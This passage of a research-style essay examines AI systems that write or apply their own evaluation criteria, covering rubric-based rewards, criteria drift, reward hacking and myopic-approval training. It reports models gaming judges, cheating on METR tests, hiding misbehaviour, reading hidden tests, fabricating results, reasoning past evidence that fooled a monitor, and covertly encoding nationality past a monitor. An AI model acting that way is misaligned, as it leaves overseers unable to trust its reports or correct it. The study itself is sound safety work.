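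### Creative autonomy

Jennings (2008), in *Developing Creativity*, asked what a program would need before people stopped seeing it as an extension of its programmer. He proposed creative autonomy, which has three conditions:

- The system evaluates work without asking anyone else for an opinion.
- It starts and guides changes to its standards without anyone telling it when or how.
- Neither its evaluations nor its changes are purely random.

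A programmer can easily meet the condition on evaluation by building in standards or having the system learn someone else's. Changing standards is harder. A system isn't guiding the change if it copies every shift in its teacher's taste or always prefers the opposite.

Jennings imagined a system that keeps separate records of what critics in general value, what each particular critic values and what it values itself. Its record of its own values starts empty. Critics rate its work, suggest changes or explain their reasons, and the system updates its records of their standards. Jennings borrowed three ideas from human psychology about how it might then develop standards of its own:

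- The system remembers its greatest successes and resists any large drop in how it rates them. If a critic it admires later attacks similar work, it adopts a standard under which the old work is still good.
- It has to explain its preferences to others. The explanations are oversimplified, but it stores them and applies them to later work.
- It tries to stay fairly close to several critics it likes, and experiments until it finds a balance between them.

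Jennings thought a single critic could manipulate all of these. The critic could give extreme and inconsistent ratings, or keep asking for explanations, until the system arrived at standards the critic liked. With many critics, no one critic could easily predict or control how their influences combined. He therefore concluded that a system needs to interact with other makers and critics to become autonomous, and that sealing it off from people would not help. He acknowledged that nobody had yet demonstrated this.

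Even if Jennings was right, his account gives little reason to expect the new standards to be good. Two of his three mechanisms depend on mistakes. In one, the system protects its old successes, and in the other, it relies on its own inaccurate explanations. The third premise of the five-part argument requires standards that people would endorse, whether or not the system developed them independently. A team that wants reliable iron reviews might well prefer standards it can steer.

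### From written principles to model-written rubrics

Developers have gradually handed the writing of criteria over to AI systems. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, people wrote a list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful of two answers. A model criticised and revised its own answers using these principles, then trained on the revisions. A model also used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and Anthropic trained a reward model on these comparisons. The model had to decide what "harmful" meant in each case, but it didn't choose the principles.

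Later methods relied more on the model's own judgement. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes two of them. In Self-Rewarding Language Models, a model judged its own answers using fixed instructions. Meta-Rewarding also had the model judge its own judgements. Nobody could read the criteria for this second step, because they were implicit in the model's parameters.

A rubric puts the criteria into words. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, usually with a reference answer to work from. The models labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. A smaller Qwen model then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o mini judged them by the rubric to produce the training reward. One way of calculating the reward was:

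reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all the criteria

The weights were 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Suppose a rubric for the iron question has one criterion of each kind:

| Criterion | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| Reports whether people felt less tired | 1.0 |
| Gives the dose | 0.7 |
| Mentions the cost | 0.3 |
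| Avoids recommending iron to people with haemochromatosis | 0.9 |

A review that meets every criterion except the one about tiredness scores 1.9 / 2.9 = 0.66, the same as a review that covers tiredness and haemochromatosis but omits the dose and the cost. The person who asked about tiredness would much prefer the second review. Gunjal and colleagues found that fixed weights could be brittle, and got better results overall when the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating.

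The table shows how models trained with rubrics from different sources scored on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria written by doctors.

| What guided the judge during training | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Its own overall impression | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A model-written rubric, made without reference answers | 32.0% |
| A human-written rubric | 34.8% |
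| A model-written rubric, made with reference answers | 35.9% |

A model without reference answers therefore wrote rubrics that were much better than none. But the gain from giving it those answers was larger than the gap between the best model-written rubrics and the human ones. Gunjal and colleagues say that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed the reference answer alone, but the scores of 32.0% and 31.7% seem too close to support this. In their main comparison, GPT-4o mini also judged the final test, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that judge scores highly.

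Generic criteria such as "the response is concise" did worse than rubrics written for each question. This is a practical reason to have models write the rubrics, since few teams could afford to pay experts to write them for 20,000 questions.

### A model that writes its own rubrics

EvoLM goes further, because the same model writes the answers and the rubrics, and training uses no human ratings or reference answers. The model is a version of Qwen with 8 billion parameters. A much smaller model, with 1.7 billion parameters, is the judge and doesn't change during training. The loop works like this:

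1. The model writes a rubric for a question.
2. It writes eight answers, and the judge scores each one by the rubric.
3. Training makes the kinds of answer that scored well more likely. The first three steps repeat for 50 rounds of training.
4. The system then pairs a current answer with one that an earlier version of the model gave to the same question. It assumes the later answer is better.
5. The model writes several new rubrics for the question, and the judge scores both answers by each rubric.
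6. Training favours the rubrics that put the later answer furthest ahead. After 50 rounds of this, the loop returns to the first step.

The reward for a rubric is:

0.7 × (later answer's score − earlier answer's score) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

If the later answer scores 0.8 and the earlier one 0.5, a rubric with a valid format earns 0.7 × (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.3 = 0.51. If both answers score 0.8, it earns 0.3. The format matters because the judge must be able to read the rubric. When Li, Xin and colleagues removed the format reward, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%.

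The trained model averaged 69.3% on twelve benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, code and general knowledge. The same kind of model averaged 66.7% when it trained on rubrics from GPT-4.1, and 67.5% when it trained on rubrics from an untrained copy of itself. Teaching the model to write better rubrics added 1.8 points, a modest gain given that changing one setting of the method at a time produced averages from 66.5% to 69.5%.

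These results depend less than they seem to on the assumption that later answers are better. In one alternative, the system paired an answer with the model's answer to a misread version of the question, and the average was still 68.6%. But each version needs some assumption about which answer is better, and a bad one would teach the model to write bad criteria.

The model's criteria also became more specific. The share that stated an expected value, such as the correct area in a geometry problem, rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In mathematics, a single criterion of this kind could carry 80% of the weight, so the small judge only had to compare answers with it. This makes judging easier, but the result depends heavily on the rubric's writer. If the model has learnt something false, it can put the same mistake in both the answer and the rubric, and the judge will reward it.

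Li, Xin and colleagues also compared the rubrics with criteria written by experts. They had the small judge rank pairs of long answers using EvoLM's rubrics, and counted how often its rankings matched those from the experts' criteria. On HealthBench they matched for 58.4% of pairs, compared with 52.5% using rubrics from GPT-4.1. Random choices would match about half the time. So EvoLM's rubrics were better than GPT-4.1's but still a poor substitute for the experts' criteria, at least with such a small judge.

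EvoLM doesn't meet Jennings's definition of creative autonomy either. The model changes its standards without human intervention, but its developers decided when it would do so (every 50 rounds) and what would count as an improvement.

### When a model is rewarded for agreeing with itself

Some methods use an even simpler signal and reward a model for being consistent. *KnowRL* (2025) describes one in which a model judges several times whether it could do a task:

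reward = number of verdicts that match the majority / total number of verdicts

If six of eight verdicts are "feasible", the reward is 0.75. If all eight are the same, the reward is 1, even if the model is wrong about what it can do.

Consistency can be a useful signal when a model is usually right, because its occasional mistakes tend to differ from its most common answer. *ConsistRM* (2026) reports that rewarding consistency improved several AI judges without human feedback. But one variation on the method led to uniform, overconfident outputs and worse results. The researchers think this variation pushed the model towards words it was confident about, including wrong ones.

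*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) describes a more extreme failure in a deliberately simple test. A small model answered 64 multiple-choice questions with one of ten letters, and training rewarded it for agreeing with itself. It mostly settled on the same letter for all the questions. Always giving the same letter earns the full reward for agreement, even though the answer is right only on questions where that letter is correct.

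A large enough bonus for varied answers prevented the collapse. But in some versions of the test, a bonus that kept a fresh model from collapsing was too small to restore one that had already collapsed. A developer who waits for clear signs of trouble may therefore need a much stronger remedy.

EvoLM may have avoided this kind of collapse because its rubrics have to separate two different answers, so giving every answer the same score earns only the reward for format. Its training also lasted only 500 rounds of updates to its answers. It is unclear whether it would keep improving over a much longer run, especially since the older models that Song and colleagues tested stopped benefiting from their own judgements within two or three rounds.

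### Criteria drift

People often don't know their own criteria until they start judging. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine people who built products with language models use a tool called EvalGen to check a model's work on 100 tweets. The model had to identify and describe up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each tweet, without using hashtags as entities.

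EvalGen suggested criteria, and the participants could edit them, add others and grade outputs as good or bad. EvalGen then wrote several automatic checks for each criterion and kept the ones that best matched the grades. Eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria. But as participants graded more outputs, they kept changing their minds about what they wanted, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift.

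Five participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and they also reinterpreted criteria they already had. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Two of the five, for example, at first rejected any output containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more outputs, they decided it was enough for most of the entities to be proper nouns.

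People also disagreed about what the same words meant. One participant thought the rule against hashtags meant that the model should ignore "#Nike". Another wanted it to list Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both the same check, which only looked for the sign and matched only one person's grades. A more capable model couldn't have satisfied both with one rule.

Shankar and colleagues concluded that people can't set all their criteria before they see the work. They thought more time might not help, because the participants' criteria depended partly on which outputs they happened to see. They compared this to the law, where new cases keep coming up that the existing rules don't settle.

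Drift can improve a standard or only make it easier to meet. The participants who settled for "most" may have realised that their original rule was unreasonable, or they may have got used to the model's mistakes. One participant instead marked an output as bad just to stay consistent with earlier grades. It can be hard to tell from the outside which of these has happened.

A model that writes criteria alone could also revise them after looking at some outputs. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) reports that models did refine and add criteria after seeing outputs, but warns that they may anchor their criteria to flawed work. Suppose every draft of an iron review covers only blood levels. A model that looks for differences between the drafts may write careful criteria about how to report blood levels but never notice that every draft omits tiredness. EvoLM has the same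 weakness, because a fault that both answers share adds nothing to the difference between their scores. A person who asked for the review because she was tired would notice the omission.

The EvalGen study also included a small test of whether human input improves the checks. It compared EvalGen, using criteria the researchers had chosen, with SPADE, an automatic system that chose its own. On product descriptions, EvalGen's four checks caught 73% of the bad outputs and SPADE's nine caught 49%, while both systems wrongly rejected 39% of the good ones. On summaries of medical conversations, each system caught 33% of the bad outputs, but EvalGen needed fewer checks.

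This comparison favours EvalGen because members of the research team also graded the outputs, which set the standard both systems had to match. The comparison also used GPT-4, now an old model. A newer model would probably guess more of the criteria people want, but in the Nike case a person would still have to tell it what they wanted.

### ChatGPT's standard of creativity

When nobody supplies a rubric, a judge has to rely on its own idea of quality. *Evaluating creative work with artificial intelligence* (Addis, Attanasi and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT 5.2 with four human judges in this situation. They judged 30 works that people in creative industries had made for an earlier experiment. Ten were drawings that had to include three triangles, three squares and three circles, ten were ways of getting from 27 to 6, and ten were short stories that had to use ten given words, including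 "cow", "forgive" and "zero".

The human judges and ChatGPT rated each work's creativity from 1 to 10. ChatGPT rated each work 20 times, each time in a new session. The researchers then measured the correlation between the human and ChatGPT rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.89 for drawings, 0.54 for mathematics and 0.55 for stories. The human judges also agreed less with one another about mathematics and stories than about drawings. With only ten works of each kind, the two lower figures are very uncertain.

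Addis and colleagues also tried replacing one human judge with ChatGPT. On a standard measure of consistency, the four human judges scored 0.78 across all 30 works. The panels with ChatGPT scored between 0.73 and 0.80, depending on which judge it replaced, so its ratings were about as consistent with the others' as another person's would have been. The human panel is a fairly weak benchmark, though, since it consisted of two graduate students, a postdoctoral researcher and a professional artist.

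ChatGPT was far more consistent with itself than the people were with one another. It gave one story a 4 in all 20 sessions, while the people gave it an average of 7. Repeating the sessions measured ChatGPT's standard more precisely but gave little evidence of whether that standard was good.

In a follow-up, the researchers had ChatGPT also rate each work on four aspects of creativity:

- how many relevant ideas it contained
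- how varied they were
- how unusual they were
- how much detail it had

Together these ratings explained about 94% of the variation in its overall scores. The researchers warn that a model with this standard may undervalue very simple work, which can be strikingly original despite having few ideas and little detail. This could explain why ChatGPT rated a story poorly when people liked it, but the study doesn't establish this.

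ChatGPT generally gave higher scores than the people did, and the difference was largest for mathematics. People tended to rate the mathematical solutions below the stories and drawings, while ChatGPT's scores showed no clear difference between the three. The people may have been biased against mathematics, as some earlier research suggests, or ChatGPT may have been too generous. The study used the people's ratings as the benchmark, so it can't determine which explanation is right without another standard for judging those ratings.

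### How to tell whether a criterion is good

This leads to a regress. Suppose a model proposes that a good iron review must report whether people felt less tired. It could defend this criterion with a more general one, that a review should help people decide whether to take iron. But a review could help someone decide quickly and wrongly, so the general criterion needs a defence too. The chain of justifications either goes on forever, returns to a criterion already used, or stops at one that nothing supports. Ancient Greek sceptics used a similar argument against claims to knowledge in general.

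The argument applies to people as much as to AI systems, so it can't show that only people should write standards. Developers can use it to identify where the chain stops in their own systems. In EvoLM, it stops at the assumption that later answers are better, and in the best version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, at the reference answers.

Adding more AI judges doesn't remove the stopping point. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, warns that when models evaluate other models' evaluations, they can agree with one another while drifting from human judgement. For instance, a preference for fluent over accurate writing can grow stronger at each level.

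The chain could stop at later outcomes. The team could follow people who acted on different iron reviews and keep a criterion if the reviews that scored well on it led to less tiredness. Developers already use checkable results to support rubrics. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work in which combining rubric scores with checkable rewards outperformed using either alone. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a rule-based check supplied part of the reward, which helped limit a model's attempts to sway its judge by praising itself.

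Outcomes can show that a criterion fails, but not which outcomes matter. One criterion might favour advice that reduces tiredness, while another favours advice that causes fewer stomach problems, and someone still has to decide which matters more. Outcomes can also arrive too late, as the Ought team pointed out about long-range forecasts and policy.

The team could also rely on people's considered verdicts. People would carefully grade a sample of reviews, and the team would keep the criteria that best reproduced their grades, much as EvalGen does with its checks. This fits the third premise because it ties the standard to what people endorse. But the team would have to decide whose verdicts to use, and at what point to take them. The two participants who disagreed about Nike had both thought about it, and several others changed their verdicts as they went along.

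Carefully considered judgments also depend on the norms of their time. Addis and colleagues note that any evaluator, human or AI, may therefore undervalue work that people later celebrate. A model that learnt its criteria from reviewers in the early 1970s, for example, might have marked down the first meta-analyses.

The remaining option is to adjust cases and principles to each other, which the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. The team changes a principle that would rule out a review they are sure is good, and changes a verdict that conflicts with a principle they trust more. No single criterion has to support all the others. Participants in the EvalGen study did something similar when they revised both their criteria and their earlier grades.

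*Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a training method that resembles this. It has a model state its rules and rewards it when the rules correctly predict what it does. When the rules and the behavior don't match, training can change either one. In one example, a model's stated rule implies that it would refuse a request, but it complies. After training, either the model refuses or the rule allows it to comply.

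Both results are consistent, but they could affect the person making the request very differently. A system that reviews the evidence on iron could likewise resolve a conflict by covering tiredness or by dropping the rule that requires it. The letter experiment shows that consistency can be worth little by itself. Mutual adjustment can improve a standard only if there are some cases the system can't give up, such as a trial result or a verdict that the team has explicitly fixed. I would let a model propose changes to both the rubric and the grades, but require a person to approve any change that turned a rejected review into an accepted one.

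## When a system is rewarded for its own favourable verdict

The argument's fourth premise is that a judge's verdicts stay accurate when developers optimise a system to earn favourable ones. A judge that is right about nearly all the work it usually sees can still become inaccurate, because optimisation changes the work it sees.

Suppose a judge scores iron reviews correctly, except that it gives full marks to any review with a certain kind of long, irrelevant reference list. About 1 in 1,000 drafts has such a list, so the judge scores about 99.9% of drafts correctly. No other draft gets full marks. Someone who submits one draft will almost never benefit from the flaw. But if a system writes 1,000 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, there is a 63% chance that it will keep a draft with the list. With 5,000 drafts, the chance is over 99%. Training by reward makes the problem worse,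 because the list becomes more common in the next round.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Reward hacking occurs when training increases how much the judge overrates the work instead of improving the work. An error that the judge and the author share doesn't necessarily cause this. If both believe that higher iron levels in the blood mean less tiredness, the judge may overrate every review by the same 10 points, but it will still rank the reviews correctly. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) notes that a fixed bias like this can't make true quality fall while the judge's score rises. That can happen only if the judge overrates some work more than other work. A shared error can therefore be exploited if only some of the reviews rely on blood levels, because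 selection will favour those reviews.

Most of the experiments below used a separate judge that didn't change during training. A system that judges itself is unlikely to be safer and may be much less safe, as with the model that earned full marks by always giving the same letter.

### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they treated a large model's scores as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, trained smaller judge models on most of those labels, and then optimised answers to get high scores from the smaller models.

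One method was best-of-*n* selection, in which a model writes *n* answers and the judge picks its favourite. Gao and colleagues measured the strength of selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the selected answers have moved from what the starting model usually writes:

divergence = ln *n* − (*n* − 1) / *n*

*d* = √divergence

true quality = *d*(*a* − *bd*)

Here a quality of 0 is the starting model's average, *a* is how fast selection improves quality at first, and *b* is how fast the judge's errors undo the gains. The table uses *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1.

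| *d* | Answers needed | True quality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | About 6 | 0.9 |
| 2 | About 150 | 1.6 |
| 3 | About 22,000 | 2.1 |
| 5 | About 200 billion | 2.5 (the peak) |
| 10 | About 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |

These values of *a* and *b* are only illustrative. The experiments stopped at 60,000 answers, where *d* is about 3.2, and nobody could reach the peak in the table by generating more answers. With a worse judge, though, quality peaks much sooner. If *b* is 0.25, it peaks at 1.0 after about 150 answers and is back to zero at *d* = 4. The judge's score keeps rising roughly in proportion to *d*, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady progress both before and after the peak.

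For training by reward, the best fit was *d*(*a* − *b* ln *d*), which also rises and then falls. Training moved the model much further from its starting point than selection did for the same improvement, so *d* can't be compared between the two methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate judge.

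If the judge's errors were normally distributed noise, as in the earlier calculation of how much a judge helps, the quality of the top-scored answer would rise more slowly than its score but would never fall. Gao and colleagues saw quality fall, so some of the judge's errors must have been concentrated in the answers that strong selection picked out.

They also found that larger judges, and judges trained on more comparisons, allowed true quality to rise further. But extra data has a limited effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for the best achievable gain and tested it with up to 300,000 comparisons:

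gain is roughly proportional to √min(ln *M*, *K*)

*M* is the number of comparisons used to train the judge, and *K* is the divergence that the developer allows. Once *K* exceeds ln *M*, further optimisation brings no real improvement and risks making the results worse. Going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 only doubles ln *M*, which raises the achievable gain by 41%. The rule fitted the experiments closely, but it applies to judges that learn from comparisons, and a general-purpose model that reads a rubric has no equivalent of *M*.

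### Newer judges and rubrics

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, with a judge's verdict as the only reward. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. The table shows the results for a model with half a billion parameters after 150 training steps with three judges from the same family.

| Judge's size | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
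| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

The larger judges were harder to fool, but none of them helped the model solve more problems. The judges may not be the cause, because training this model with the answer key produced no detectable gain either. A model three times its size gained about 5 percentage points from the answer key, but no judge raised its average accuracy by more than 4 points at any stage.

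The accepted mistakes were often ordinary. In one fluent solution, the model correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but in the last line it added these up to 31 instead of 41. The largest of the three judges accepted the solution.

A rubric gives a judge more specific things to check, but the judge can misapply it, and the rubric itself can have gaps. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) distinguished these two failures in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a model to answer medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three stronger models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, then checked the judge's verdicts.

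At regular intervals, the researchers looked at the criteria that the judge had newly marked as met. On medical questions, the share of these that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% with the weak judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with the strong one. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, such as passing an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion, but the weak judge made about seven times as many.

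Using the strong judge didn't make up for gaps in the rubric. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they rated the trained model's answer better than the original model's on 85.8% of questions, but without the rubric they rated the original model's answer better on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

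About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Listing what an iron review should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead, so a system can improve its score by mentioning more. In Wiggins's terms, the judge applied *E* fairly well, but *E* left out much of what makes an answer good. This evidence is limited because the overall verdicts also came from AI models, and no person checked whether patients or doctors would prefer the shorter answers.

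Developers can also over-optimise the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a team that adjusted a judge's instructions until its verdicts matched human labels 80% of the time on 15 cases. On the full set of 54, agreement was 51.9%.

### Why inventiveness makes this worse

A flaw in a judge does no harm until a system tries something that exploits it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction:

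exposure = answers per round × share that use the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts

Suppose a system writes 10,000 iron reviews. If 1% contain a flaw that the judge accepts 20% of the time, the system earns 20 undeserved rewards. If 0.01% contain a flaw that the judge accepts 90% of the time, it earns about one. Training will probably reinforce the first flaw, although the judge is much more likely to accept the second when it appears.

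Lyu and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems by planting 14 kinds of empty or irrelevant answer in a small model's training data at different rates. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation took hold, the model first exploited the flaw to which it had the most exposure. The flaw that the judge accepted most often came first in only six. A judge's accuracy on normal answers was a poor guide to whether the model would exploit it. One judge was right about 97.9% of the model's normal answers, yet the model learnt to exploit it in all three runs on hard problems. The model exploited a related judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

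An inventive system tries a wider range of methods, so it should be more likely to find flaws in the judging that a more conventional system would never reach. People are also likely to give it harder problems. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, where honest answers seldom succeed, so an accepted exploit stands out from the other attempts and has a larger effect on training.

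This is partly an extrapolation. Without planted examples, the small model almost never produced these answers (19 times in 174,760), and it didn't learn to exploit the judge. Gao and colleagues also found that a model five times larger over-optimised no more than a smaller one. But these models only wrote answers, while an agent can run experiments and learn how its work is scored. In the research and engineering studies described earlier, agents kept finding tricks that nobody had predicted, and in one of them exploits far outnumbered novel approaches.

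Loopholes can also make it hard to measure how capable a system is. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It defined cheating as trying to score better by exploiting bugs in the test or using a forbidden strategy, and it detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up.

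| How METR counted cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range the tasks can measure |

METR considered none of these figures robust. Counting cheating attempts as failures may underestimate the model's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Excluding those attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR added that the wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the cheating rate doesn't depend only on the model.

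METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be mainly trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked.

### Exploitation, motivated reasoning and misreporting

An iron review can get an undeserved score without any dishonesty if training has made long reference lists more common. An agent that has spent hours on one search might also dismiss signs that the search missed important trials. Or it might know that it left trials out and report that it included them all. The score is equally wrong in all three cases, but the remedies are different.

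There is strong evidence that a system can exploit a flaw in its judge without seeing the score. In best-of-*n* selection, true quality can fall even though the model that writes the answers doesn't change. The mistaken sum of 31 pictures also requires no knowledge of the judge. So when a system takes advantage of a flaw, that alone is weak evidence that it represents the flaw or intends to exploit it.

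Motivated reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way supports what one is already doing. The best evidence of it comes from Anthropic's assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 kept concluding that its surroundings were simulated, despite considerable evidence that they were real. Fresh copies shown individual pieces of this evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system.

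Part of that difference may have a more innocent explanation, since the fresh copies hadn't read the misleading instructions. But Anthropic also edited the record to make it clearer that the system was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. An honest mistake about the facts would hardly explain that. Anthropic found no single cause in training, and newer models showed less biased reasoning.

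None of these models was grading its own work, so the evidence is only indirectly relevant to self-evaluation. But an agent that judges its own iron review has to decide whether an awkward finding means it should start again, and the same bias could easily affect that decision.

Misreporting is deliberate only if the model knows the report is false. A model can invent a result the way it invents a reference, because it is a plausible continuation of the text. In its GPT-5.6 documentation, quoted by R&D World, OpenAI acknowledges cases of "fabricating research results", but that phrase leaves open whether the model knew the results were false. METR's report that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour is stronger evidence of deliberate misreporting, because concealment makes sense only if the model has some representation of what its overseers would object to.

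METR gave no rate for concealment, and Anthropic found no concealment in its four incidents. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI could detect and report such behaviour. If later models seem much better behaved, they may have improved or may have learnt to avoid detection. METR wrote that an ordinary test before release can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Separating the maker from the judge

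The simplest remedy is to have a different system, or at least a fresh copy, judge the work. This should help most against motivated reasoning, since the new judge has no stake in the earlier work. But the judge also has to assess the evidence independently. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning persuaded the monitor that its surroundings were simulated. A team could withhold the original system's reasoning from the judge, but this would also hide useful information about how that system reached its conclusions.

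Separating the judge from the model in training does much less to prevent exploitation. The judges in the experiments by Wang and by Mahmoud and colleagues were all separate. A stronger judge helped in both studies, but stronger judges cost more to run, and training uses them many thousands of times.

Using several judges doesn't remove the flaws they share. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes how training can turn a judge's tendency into a firm rule in the model that learns from it. If the judges in a panel share a doubt about some kind of answer, the trained model may refuse to give that kind of answer at all. Similarly, a panel that slightly undervalues reviews with uncertain conclusions could teach a system never to admit uncertainty.

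Developers can also make the rubric harder to exploit. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Rubric Dropout removes a random selection of criteria at each training step, so that the system never optimises for exactly the same rubric twice. RubricArmor instead repairs defects in the rubric before training starts. However, Rubric Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote, and RubricArmor can repair only the defects that a person or model has noticed.

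### Withheld tests

A withheld test measures work in a way that was not used in selection or training. It can expose exploitation, motivated reasoning and misreporting without requiring knowledge of the system's motives. Anthropic's August study used such tests, and the five iron reviews set aside earlier would serve the same purpose.

The test has to measure something other than what the system was optimised for. If Mahmoud and colleagues had withheld some medical questions but scored them with the same kind of rubric, the trained model would have passed. Its faults became visible only when the judges stopped using the rubric.

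A withheld test also becomes less reliable if a team keeps using it to choose between versions, as happened to the test set in Anthropic's April study. The team then needs new reviews, and experts have to grade them. If the system is an agent, the team must also keep the test hidden from it. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol obtain information about hidden tests during its evaluation.

### Approving steps without rewarding their results

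Some loopholes need more than one step. A system that writes both the criteria for an iron review and the review itself could learn to write easy criteria and then meet them. Ordinary training by reward encourages this because the high score for the review also reinforces the choice of easy criteria.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, proposed removing that credit. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In simplified form, the two kinds of training reward an action as follows:

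ordinary training: reward now + expected rewards from later steps

MONA: reward now + the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later

The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. The system can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that look sensible to the overseer in advance. If the system set easy criteria, it would not be rewarded for that choice when its work later passed a review against them.

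The researchers tried this on a programming task much like the iron example. A model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. It received one reward for correct tests and another if the program passed them. With ordinary training, the model learnt to write correct but very easy tests. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on better tests that the researchers had withheld. With MONA, the measured reward was lower and the programs were better, although both versions used the same rewards at each step.

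In a second task, a model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the summary alone. The researchers had rigged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's finances did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the summaries conveyed nationality without alerting a monitor. The researchers discovered this by changing the nationality in each application, which changed the decisions. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the decisions. In a third, much simpler task, a program that moved blocks on a grid learnt to defeat a camera under ordinary training but not under MONA.

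MONA doesn't help with one-step loopholes, such as the fluent solution with a wrong sum, and it still rewards a system for making a proposal look better than it is. The protection disappears if the overseer's estimate depends on results. When the researchers based approval on what happened after another model continued the task, the loan summaries began to convey nationality again.

This is especially difficult for criteria. Under MONA, the overseer must approve them before seeing the review they lead to, but participants in the EvalGen study often didn't know what they wanted until they had seen some outputs. Experience with earlier reviews would help. On a long project, the overseer would also need to understand a lot of the earlier work to judge whether the next step was useful, which could take up much of the time delegation was meant to save.

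MONA's biggest drawback is that it can hold back invention. When the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, it played a move, known as Move 37, that experts at first took for a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a system trained with MONA would probably not have learnt the move, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. It was safe to reward Move 37 by its result because the rules of Go define winning exactly, whereas a new way to review the evidence on iron could score highly through either a breakthrough or a loophole. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of January 2025, when they thought that the risks were still limited and that monitoring would catch most problems.

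## How reliable a system must be, and who answers for its work

Withheld tests and careful overseers remove only some errors. The argument's fifth premise is that the remaining errors are rare and recoverable enough for the work. A team can test this premise only if it counts the right errors.

### What reliability means

For someone deciding whether to delegate, the most useful measure of reliability is the rate of serious errors that pass unnoticed under the conditions of use:

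unnoticed serious errors = rate of serious errors × share that the checks miss

Suppose a clinic has a system write iron reviews for individual patients, and 2% of the reviews recommend iron to someone who shouldn't take it. If a doctor catches nine in ten of these, 0.2% of the reviews mislead a patient. If the doctor is rushed and catches only half, 1% do, which is five times as many from the same system. The conditions of use therefore include the doctor's workload as well as the questions patients ask.

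Average quality is a different measure from the rate of serious errors. A system whose reviews average 85 out of 100 and contain this error 2% of the time may write better overall, but the clinic should prefer one whose reviews average 75 and contain it 0.1% of the time.

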